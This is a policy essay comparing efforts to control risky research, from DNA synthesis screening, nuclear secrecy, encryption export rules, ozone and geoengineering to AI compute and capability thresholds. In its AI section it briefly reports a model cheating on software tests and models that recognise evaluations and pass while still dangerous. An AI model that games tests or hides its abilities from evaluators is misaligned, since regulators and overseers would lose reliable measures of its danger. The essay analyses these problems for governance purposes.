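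Mirror life is at the early stage of Collingridge's dilemma, when a technology is still easy to control. No industry depends on mirror cells, and few laboratories could try to make them. The loss from restricting them, c in the worked example, is therefore small, so even a low probability of danger could justify restriction.

### Checks on orders for synthetic DNA

Many laboratories order DNA from companies that make it to a specified sequence. These suppliers can check the sequence and the customer before shipping, regardless of what the researcher has declared to a funder. This screening controls supply, as the limits on AI chips do.

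In 2002 researchers made poliovirus from chemically synthesised DNA. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the controls that followed as a series of reactive steps by companies and the government. Many DNA suppliers began to screen orders voluntarily. Gammack, an executive at one of these suppliers, calls for binding rules in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* and warns that a supplier that skips the checks may win the order.

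ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that a federal framework of April 2024 required researchers with government life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screened orders. The White House replaced that framework on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline Trump had set. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the new policy requires recipients of federal life-science money to use only certified suppliers when they buy synthetic DNA and RNA or benchtop synthesizers (machines that make DNA inside a laboratory).

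To be certified, a supplier must:

- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- check who its customers are;
- report suspicious orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

A benchtop machine must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from further funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution. NIH grantees have until 13 July 2027 to comply with the rules for DNA and RNA and until 11 October for machines. The older requirements apply in the meantime.

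These rules are stricter than voluntary screening, but they leave several ways around them. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting in *Science*, gives the main criticisms. The MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt warned that someone could split a dangerous sequence into short pieces and order them from different companies. Gronvall pointed out that the rules don't cover benchtop machines already in use, and that scientists can modify existing organisms without ordering a whole new sequence.

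Screening can also miss harmful sequences. Most software looks for resemblance to known pathogens and toxins, but AI can help someone design a sequence that looks unfamiliar and keeps a harmful function. The earlier federal standard was due to shift from resemblance to function on 13 October. Eleven days earlier, Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, noted that the promised guidance on how to do this had not appeared. NIST must now write the standards and test the software, and its funding for this is uncertain.

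Private buyers remain outside the rules unless their suppliers choose to screen everyone. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) reports that a Senate bill would cover all suppliers by directing the commerce secretary to require screening. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of DNA companies in signing an open letter for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies' support shows little about their attitude to regulation in general, because the burden would fall mainly on DNA suppliers. The suppliers' support is better evidence that screening is affordable, although they would also gain if their cheaper rivals had to screen.

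American rules can't cover every foreign DNA supplier. China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, so a buyer could try to order from a company under looser rules. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful that foreign suppliers will adopt screening to keep access to the American market. That incentive is strongest for companies with many American customers and absent for those with none.

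### What the stem cell limits cost

It is hard to measure how much research these rules have prevented, because nobody can count the experiments scientists never proposed. The closest thing to a measurement concerns a restriction the US government imposed for moral reasons. In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to existing cell lines, so that taxpayers would not encourage the destruction of more embryos. States and private funders could still pay for work on new lines.

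*Growing Stem Cells* (Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern, 2012) estimated the effect by counting later papers that cited the field's founding work. It compared papers by American authors with papers by authors elsewhere, before and after the policy. For comparison, it also used papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that was discovered at about the same time and that the policy did not affect. If American stem cell research fell behind while American work on RNA interference kept pace, a general decline in American biology could not explain the difference.

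They found that American output was 35% to 40% below what they would have expected without the policy. This does not mean that output fell by that much, since the field was growing worldwide. The shortfall was concentrated between 2001 and 2003 and then narrowed, mainly because of researchers at elite American institutions and researchers with foreign partners.

The estimate depends on the comparison groups. If foreign laboratories worked faster because American ones had slowed down, some of the measured gap was research that moved from the US to other countries. Citation counts also can't show whether the missing papers would have led to treatments.

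Scientists with other money or foreign partners found ways to continue, so the funding limit permanently blocked at most some of the work and delayed or moved much of the rest. Such a limit may satisfy a government that objects to paying for the research. It does much less for a government that fears an accident from dangerous research, because moving an experiment to another country or a private company doesn't make it safer.

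The NIH has since imposed a narrower limit of the same kind. In January 2026 it stopped considering new embryonic stem cell lines for its registry, according to Harvard Medical School's list, but left the approved lines eligible for funding. The limit will mostly affect projects that need new lines, and researchers who can work with the approved ones should lose little.

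## What do nuclear physics, cryptography, ozone and geoengineering show?

Biologists could often get around a funding limit by moving an experiment to another country or finding another funder. The physicists who worried about uranium in 1939 had a harder problem, because they wanted to control a measurement that any well-equipped laboratory could make and that nobody could make secret again after a journal had printed it.

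### A secret that needed everyone's agreement

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realised that a nuclear chain reaction might release enormous energy. Two years later he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. He expected many people to consider it "premature to take some action until it will be too late", a worry that anticipates the Collingridge dilemma. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Britain's leading physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind.

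News that uranium nuclei could split reached New York in January 1939. A neutron causes the split, so if each split released enough new neutrons, the reaction could spread through the metal. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep such work quiet. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men believed they were being conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility. Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that he had thought it meant assuming the reaction would happen and taking precautions.

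By the end of March, Szilard and his friends had a detailed plan. Physicists would still send their papers to journals to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists and a competing group in Washington agreed, as did Niels Bohr, though he had doubts. Fermi had reluctantly accepted a delay because most of his colleagues wanted one.

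Frédéric Joliot in Paris refused to keep his results secret. Szilard had written to him in February, promising a cable if American physicists decided on secrecy, but weeks passed without one. Fermi wrote two days after Szilard and mentioned only that he was working on the same problem. Joliot's team concluded that the idea had been dropped and published its finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons. When the full proposal arrived, the team doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees. They also feared losing credit and funding to whoever published first, and thought Germany would get the manuscripts anyway. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history published in 1945, gives the simpler reason that an American group had already published a letter on the subject.

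One refusal ended a plan that most of the relevant laboratories supported. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate that each split released three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries started official research.

American physicists did achieve secrecy in the summer of 1940, as Germany defeated France. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send him papers that might need to be kept secret, and a committee of physicists decided which to hold back. Participation was voluntary, and Breit expected to publish the withheld papers later with their original dates. His task was easier than Szilard's because he needed agreement in only one country, where nearly all important physics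 papers went through one journal.

The most valuable secret was probably Fermi's measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. This made carbon a suitable moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor so that the chain reaction can continue. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the result, but a senior colleague eventually persuaded him. German scientists later measured carbon, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they never got enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war, though this is hard to judge because the German project had other weaknesses. The secrecy also misled America's British allies, whose researchers came to regard carbon as an unlikely choice. Issues in Science and Technology reports that Soviet physicists noticed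 the shortage of American papers and took it as confirmation that a weapon was possible.

### Counting metal

After the war, Congress made secrecy the default through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Information about designing nuclear weapons or producing their materials was "born secret", meaning it was classified from the moment it existed, whoever discovered it, until the government released it. The Act also gave the government a monopoly on fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. The Soviet Union still tested a bomb in 1949, with help from wartime spies. The Act's restrictions also strained relations with Britain and kept private companies out of nuclear power until Congress amended the Act in 1954.

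In 1979 the US government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The journalist had pieced it together from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper published similar information.

The first attempt at international control also failed. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines. No country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned and existing bombs destroyed before the controls, and neither government trusted the other enough to go first. The American plan would have left the United States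 with a monopoly while other countries opened themselves to inspection, and the Soviet proposal would have required it to disarm before anyone could check whether others were building bombs.

The system that eventually worked was less ambitious. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects civilian nuclear material, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons to accept its safeguards on all their nuclear material. Inspectors audit each plant much as an accountant audits a warehouse:

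material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. Accounting alone can't always detect a loss of that size. If a plant handles 8,000 kg a year and the measurements are accurate to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also use seals, cameras and unannounced visits.

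These safeguards don't depend on keeping physics secret. In an American experiment in the 1960s, a few physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience designed a credible nuclear bomb using public sources. They could not have built it without fissile material, which takes large, expensive plants to produce.

Safeguards have failed when governments hid whole facilities. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites, and the agency then sought wider inspection powers. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, though President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. Safeguards can't explain all of the difference, because security guarantees from allies explain part of it.

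### When the controlled thing is mathematics

Cryptography, the science of keeping messages secret, requires no material like plutonium that governments can control. Governments did most of the serious research until the 1970s. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line.

The following summer, an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes, wrote as a private member to the engineering society that organised the field's conferences. He warned that presenting such research to foreigners might violate arms-export law. Hellman took legal advice and presented his students' papers himself at the next conference, so that the students would not bear the risk. In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two patent applications, but lifted both within months after the inventors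 protested. The NSA then settled for a voluntary system in which authors could send it papers for review before publication.

For a time, the government had more success controlling products. American law classed strong encryption as a munition, and in the early 1990s companies could generally export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all.

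| Key length | Possible keys | Public demonstration of trying them |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | A French student did it in eight days in 1995, using idle computers |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | A specially built machine did it in under three days in 1998 |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | None |

A longer key adds very little computation for the user but makes encryption exponentially harder to break, so no export limit could keep encryption both useful to customers and easy for the NSA to break. Foreign programmers could read the published mathematics and write strong encryption software for ordinary computers. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted more than 800 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Printed books were exempt from the export controls, so supporters of the American encryption program PGP published its code as a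 book, which volunteers abroad scanned into a computer.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court after the government told him that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech protected by the First Amendment. An appeals court agreed in May 1999 that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on publication. The court withdrew its ruling so that it could rehear the case, but it never did, because the government relaxed the rules in January 2000. The new rules let companies export most retail encryption of any strength after one technical review. The *Bernstein* case is therefore a weaker precedent than people often suppose. Later in 2000 another appeals court did rule that source code is protected speech, but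 it left open how far the government may restrict it.

Commercial pressure probably mattered at least as much as the courts, since American companies were losing sales and online shopping needed secure payments. The controls delayed the spread of strong encryption for several years, as the NSA wanted. They also did lasting damage, since researchers found in 2015 that many websites still supported the weakened export-grade encryption of the 1990s and that an attacker could trick browsers into using it.

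### A treaty signed before the proof

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were drifting up to the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light would break them apart there and release chlorine, which would attack the ozone that shields life from the same light:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so it can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Laboratory work supported each reaction, but nobody had yet observed ozone loss in the atmosphere.

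The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 based on this hypothesis. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss of ozone at about 7% in 1976, 16.5% in 1979 and only 2% to 4% in 1984. A legislator who had waited for the estimates to settle would have had good reason to relax in 1984. The next year, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica dropped severely each spring, which none of the models had predicted.

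Scientists still disagreed about the cause of the Antarctic ozone loss when 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Some blamed chlorine, while others suspected changes in air movement. Two weeks later, researchers who had flown instruments through the hole reported that ozone fell sharply where chlorine monoxide (ClO) rose. The treaty therefore came before the strongest evidence, but diplomats already had much more than conjecture to go on, including 13 years of research on atmospheric chemistry and an unexplained hole.

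The first version of the treaty required developed countries to cut five CFCs only by half by the end of the 1990s. It obliged members to review the science at least every four years and allowed a qualified majority to tighten the schedule for everyone without a new round of ratification. In 1990 members agreed to end CFC production in developed countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. Poorer countries had more time and received money to help them comply.

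Several circumstances made this easier than most environmental problems. A few chemical companies made nearly all CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply. Substitutes were feasible, and the large producers could expect to sell them. American companies faced possible restrictions at home, so they preferred rules that also bound their foreign competitors. The treaty limited trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join.

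Compliance can also be measured, because CFCs mix through the atmosphere and instruments can detect very small amounts. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again soon after. Most of the ozone layer should return to its 1980 level by about 2040, and the ozone over Antarctica by the 2060s, according to the treaty's 2022 scientific assessment.

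### Experiments too small to do harm

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. The best-known method is to spray particles into the stratosphere, imitating volcanoes. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the world by 0.2 to 0.6°C in the following year, as Poulin notes in *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026). Another method would brighten clouds over the sea with salt spray.

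The best-known planned experiment, Harvard's SCoPEx, would have been tiny. SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments* puts the planned release at between 100 g and 2 kg of particles, mostly calcium carbonate, from a balloon. The researchers wanted to see how the particles mixed and spread, and to improve computer models. The Keutsch Group, the Harvard laboratory running the project, said any later test with sulphate would use less of it than an airliner emits in a minute. Although the researchers had set up an oversight process, Indigenous groups and environmental organisations forced them to call off a test flight in Sweden, and they abandoned the project in 2024.

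That April, a University of Washington team began spraying sea salt from a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California. According to Scientific American's *Geoengineering Test Quietly Launches Salt Crystals into Atmosphere*, the organisers limited publicity to avoid a backlash. City councillors learned of the test from the New York Times and voted unanimously to stop it. GAO, the US congressional watchdog, notes that one cancellation was reportedly due to a lack of transparency and public engagement. SCoPEx was cancelled despite its openness, but the secrecy in Alameda gave the council a separate reason to object.

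Serious opponents mostly worried about what the experiment could lead to, rather than the 2 kg of chalk itself. They fear that even physically harmless research will make deployment more likely and weaken the will to cut emissions, and that a few rich countries will decide for everyone. If a country began large-scale cooling and then stopped suddenly, the suppressed warming would return quickly. Hundreds of researchers have signed the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement. The campaign called for an end to public funding for research into the field, according to Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026).

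Supporters of geoengineering research reply that blocking experiments also prevents people from learning about the risks. Symes (2026), in *Exploring Climate Cooling*, argues that uncertainty is a reason to investigate, because governments might otherwise deploy the technology in a crisis without good evidence. He directs a £56.8 million British programme of 22 projects, a few of them outdoors. Each outdoor test needs local consultation, a published environmental assessment and approval from an independent committee. As of April 2026, the programme had not confirmed a British site for any outdoor test.

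The argument from learning is sound for some questions and weak for others. By releasing 2 kg of particles, researchers can learn how they clump and disperse, but not how a planetary programme would affect rainfall in Africa or Asia, or whether governments would cut emissions more slowly. Researchers can study rainfall with models, and one international modelling project has already produced 170 papers. *Solar geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel* (2026) reports that David Keith, who helped lead SCoPEx, said in September 2026 that trusted assessment of existing science is needed much more than new science. If he is right, cancelling the experiments did less harm than their supporters claim. *Why blocking sunlight to cool Earth is becoming a global policy concern* (Mathur, 2026) reports that the UN Environment Programme reached a less favourable judgement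 that month. The agency found major gaps in knowledge and said that current evidence did not support the technology as a viable response to climate change.

Some researchers have continued geoengineering research without releasing particles. *Von Mikroplastik in der Luft bis zum Strahlenschutz mit Pilzen* (2026) reports that a balloon launched from northern Sweden on 17 October 2026 carried a German student experiment called CLOUDS. It was designed to pass sunlight through a sealed chamber of calcium carbonate, the main material SCoPEx had planned to use, and compare it with light on a particle-free path. This method can show how the particles scatter light but not how they spread, which was SCoPEx's main question.

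Public opposition has had much less effect on companies. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, sells "cooling credits" and launches balloons of sulphur dioxide. After its flights in Mexico led the government to announce plans for a ban, the company moved to Nevada and California. By May 2025 it had released about 0.1 tonnes, at least 50 times the largest release planned for SCoPEx, and according to Poulin it was still launching in February 2026. The US Environmental Protection Agency has demanded information but has not stopped the flights. Another company, Stardust, has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and hopes to sell to governments (Young 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). Informal pressure works best on people who depend on public trust and university approval, and a company with private money and no need for a host city can ignore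 it for longer.

State legislatures have tried to ban geoengineering, often because lawmakers confused it with the "chemtrails" conspiracy theory, which holds that aircraft secretly spray the public with chemicals. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* counted 70 bills in 29 states in the 2026 legislative sessions, and one became law. It lists bans in Tennessee, Florida and Louisiana, whereas Poulin lists only the first two.

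Florida bans releases made "for the express purpose" of affecting the weather, climate or sunlight, so the same release may be legal if it has another purpose. People could therefore disagree about whether the ban covers research with more than one use. Australian scientists spray sea salt over the Great Barrier Reef to protect the coral from heat. SRM360 reports that they consider this local adaptation, although the same technique could cool the planet if others scaled it up.

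No international agreement regulates geoengineering research. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) warns that governments and companies increasingly pursue the technologies for strategic advantage. The European Union has offered €35 million for research that would include ways to detect an intervention and trace who was responsible. Both opponents and supporters of geoengineering have reason to want detection, because it is useful whether or not governments eventually allow the technology.

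### Choosing cases to fit the conclusion

Both supporters and opponents of early regulation can cite famous cases. Ozone seems to show that governments should act before the proof is complete, while cryptography seems to show that trying to do so isn't worthwhile. Either side can cite nuclear secrecy. Weart concludes from the physicists' censorship of 1940 that late secrecy may be much better than none, while Issues in Science and Technology presents the secrecy that followed as a warning about bureaucratic overreach.

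The sample is also biased toward famous cases. Suppose people raised 100 early alarms about new technologies and 10 proved right. If historians remember all 10 but only 5 of the 90 false ones, two-thirds of the remembered alarms will have been right, although the true share was one in ten. The bias can also run the other way, because people may forget a correct alarm if precautions prevented the accident.

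A few cases also can't show which of their many differences mattered. The ozone treaty covered chemicals with few producers, good substitutes and measurable emissions, and its members could tighten the schedule. Diplomats later copied much of its design for greenhouse gases, with a framework convention in 1992 and a protocol with binding limits in 1997. Scientists can measure carbon dioxide too, but its sources are spread across the whole economy, and substitutes for fossil fuels were expensive at the time. Global emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since 1990. The comparison suggests that the ozone treaty succeeded more because of the structure of the CFC industry than because of its legal design, though someone who studied only that treaty could easily have concluded the opposite.

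## Is AI research easier or harder to control than those fields?

AI research shares some features with each of the fields that governments and scientists have tried to control. The table compares it with four of them on features that helped earlier rules work or made them fail.

| | AI research | Gene splicing, 1970s | Pathogen research | Nuclear physics | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
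| Number of actors | Five to ten US companies at the frontier; many more people work on algorithms | University laboratories, then a few start-ups | Mostly publicly funded laboratories | A few laboratories in 1939; nine nuclear-armed states now | Anyone who could follow the papers |
| Scarce physical input | Advanced chips and electricity for large runs; little for small tests | None once joining DNA became easy | Pathogen samples or synthetic DNA | Uranium and plutonium | None |
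| Visibility from outside | High for data centres, low for the work inside them | Low | Low until publication | Low for measurements, higher for production plants | Almost none until publication |
| Funder's leverage | Weak, since investors and customers pay | Strong over universities, weak over companies | Strong over federal grantees, weak elsewhere | Very strong in the US after 1946 | Weak |
| Commercial and military stakes | Both very high | Commercial from 1976; military mostly hidden | Commercial low; military potentially high | Military first, then electricity | Both high by the 1990s |
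| Speed | New models every few months | Three years from the first spliced plasmids to federal rules | Most categories of dangerous experiment unchanged since 2004 | Under seven years from the discovery of fission to a bomb | 24 years from Diffie and Hellman's paper to relaxed export rules |

The small number of leading companies helps regulators most. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts five to ten American firms that build frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. In this respect AI is more like CFCs, which a handful of companies made, than encryption software, which programmers around the world could write. Regulators' biggest disadvantage is the speed of AI development. Another is the lack of a dominant public funder like the NIH, which controlled gene splicing almost entirely through its grants.

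How much the scarce hardware helps regulators depends on the stage of research. A large training run is like plutonium production because both need enormous plants. An idea for training a model more cheaply is more like a new cipher, which people can copy for free. A rule that works well for one may be useless for the other, so its effectiveness depends heavily on what it measures.

### Counting computation

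Training computation is the closest equivalent to fissile material. Developers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. According to CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from a policy centre at Georgetown University, it is relatively easy to define, measure and verify. An outsider who knows the hardware can estimate it:

FLOP = number of chips × top speed of each chip × running time × share of top speed achieved.

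Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second in this kind of training, so in 95 days the chips could have done at most 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵, which implies that the chips averaged about a third of their top speed. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 chips in 2025 and used around half of OpenAI's supply for three months.

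A project of that size is hard to hide from chip suppliers and electricity companies. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that regulators could predict roughly how large an advance to expect. In pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, performance has followed scaling laws that relate it to the resources used in a run.

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and three American states use 10²⁶ to define a frontier model. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, finds no strong technical basis for these definitions. When the US government first used the higher figure in 2023, no model on the market had reached it. Grok 3 became the first to do so in February 2025. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) described 10²⁶ as above the frontier, so it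 would apply only to models stronger than any that existed at the time.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that about 30 public models were over the lower threshold in April 2025 and two were over the higher one. Its median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 165 over the lower threshold and 81 over the higher. The 90% range for the higher threshold is wide, from 45 to 148, but even 45 is far more than the few exceptional models lawmakers had in mind.

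The thresholds also miss capable models. Epoch AI publishes an index that combines a model's results on many tests into one score, along with estimates of training computation where it has them.

| Model | Released | Estimated FLOP | Over 10²⁵ | Over 10²⁶ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No | 150 |
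| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | No | No | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | No | No | 148 |

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores 22 points more than GPT-4 and used just over a quarter of the computation, yet it falls below both thresholds. Grok 4 exceeds both, although it used about 86 times as much computation as Kimi K2.5 for almost the same score. Epoch AI labels the computation figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and the index measures general ability rather than danger. But errors of a few points can't explain the 22-point gap.

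One reason for the decay is that better algorithms get more out of each operation. Another is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs and gains much of its ability at a fraction of the cost. A third is post-training, the later stages that teach a model to reason and carry out tasks. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that most developers used to spend about 100 times as much computation on pretraining as on post-training. From around September 2024, new reasoning techniques let them cut pretraining roughly tenfold for the same performance. In Epoch's illustration, a model that would have cost $202 million to train could now cost $22 million.

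Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably used less training computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, while outperforming it on many useful tasks. It expected the decline to be temporary, because the computation used in post-training was growing too fast to stay a small share of the total for long. If Epoch is right, training computation will again rise with each generation, but a threshold based on it would still be a poor guide to which of two models is more capable.

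Counting also becomes harder as training becomes more complicated. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computation that one model uses to write training data for another, or a failed run that the developer restarts. They also describe a model above the threshold that discovers a much more efficient design, which its developer then uses to train a new model below the threshold. A legislature could decide each case, but companies would have an incentive to organize their training so that less of it counted.

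*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests using computation as an initial filter to select models for closer examination. That examination can clear harmless models above the computation threshold, but nobody would examine dangerous models below it.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, however its developer trained it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, tests hacking ability with a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The model has to complete a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A rule could require stronger safeguards for any model that gets past a certain step. Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4 would face the same requirements if they performed equally well.

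The main difficulty is that the tests become too easy. METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in 2026, was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the model's cheating, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. A legal threshold of 40 hours could have put the model on either side. The range can be wide even without cheating. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks, but a legal threshold needs a test that stays reliable for years.

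A model that recognises a test may pass it and still be dangerous in use. Conversely, if agents do much worse on real work than on tests, as Naam estimates, a capability threshold based on test scores would take effect too soon.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object that if finding a dangerous ability triggers new duties, a developer has a reason not to look for it. The public depends heavily on developers' own research into these abilities, so a rule that discouraged this research could leave everyone knowing less about them. Mandatory tests by outsiders would weaken the incentive not to look, though they could find only the dangers that someone had thought to test for.

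A capability test also can't be run until a model exists. Dangerous abilities may emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess, so a rule that relies on the test can restrict what a developer does with a dangerous model but can't reliably prevent the developer from creating one.

Maldonado wants a federal testing body to write a definition based on capabilities and update it regularly. She points to the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, which refers to the most advanced models instead of a fixed figure. A relative definition keeps the number of regulated models small. However, a purely relative threshold would eventually stop covering a model that helps with cyber attacks, even though the model could still do harm after better ones appear.

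### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid much of this by making the rules depend on the developer. As an illustration, they suggest covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general-purpose AI. A legislator who knows little about machine learning can understand that figure, and the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the list of models.

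They compare AI companies with banks. A pill does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve one drug at a time. But a bank's products can become dangerous overnight if its internal controls fail, so many of the rules apply to the bank itself. Similarly, an AI model that seems safe alone may be dangerous when combined with the company's other systems. For example, one model might be a very capable agent with no hazardous knowledge of biology, and another might be weaker but have that knowledge. A developer that tested them separately could miss what they can do together.

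A company-based rule can cover risks that do not come from a model's properties, such as a foreign government stealing a powerful algorithm, an employee sabotaging safety systems, or the company quietly abolishing an internal check on its own decisions. It can also cover experiments and internal use, and it can apply before a model is finished. This makes it the best fit for regulating research rather than products.

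Ball and Ramakrishnan would use a company's size to decide whether a law applies to it, but size is only a rough guide to danger. A company that spends $100 million on efficient methods or distillation may produce a model that would have cost a larger competitor billions, and a foreign developer may not be subject to the rules at all. Revenue is no better, because a laboratory can do frontier research for years on investors' money without selling anything. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules based on models and uses should still have a place, and they leave open what a covered company would have to do, so most of the argument about regulation remains unsettled.

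### Perplexity as a measure of progress

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another measure. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* sets out his case for tracking how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

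log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of this score, and a lower figure means better prediction. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which is a perplexity of 2.7 if OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual. In that case, the model was on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. GPT-4 scored 0.91. OpenAI measured these scores on its own internal computer code, so they are weak evidence of how well the models predict in general.

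Pachocki reports that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be. He also expects models at that level to be better at recognising tests and harder to audit, so he wants developers to agree on limits that none of them will cross until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough, with a concrete milestone for each limit. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he did not set the first limit or a date for it.

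A limit on perplexity would capture gains from more efficient algorithms, which can escape a compute threshold because they lower perplexity without extra computation. Developers can also calculate perplexity during pretraining and could stop a run as it neared the limit, whereas many capability tests are informative only once the model can follow instructions and use tools.

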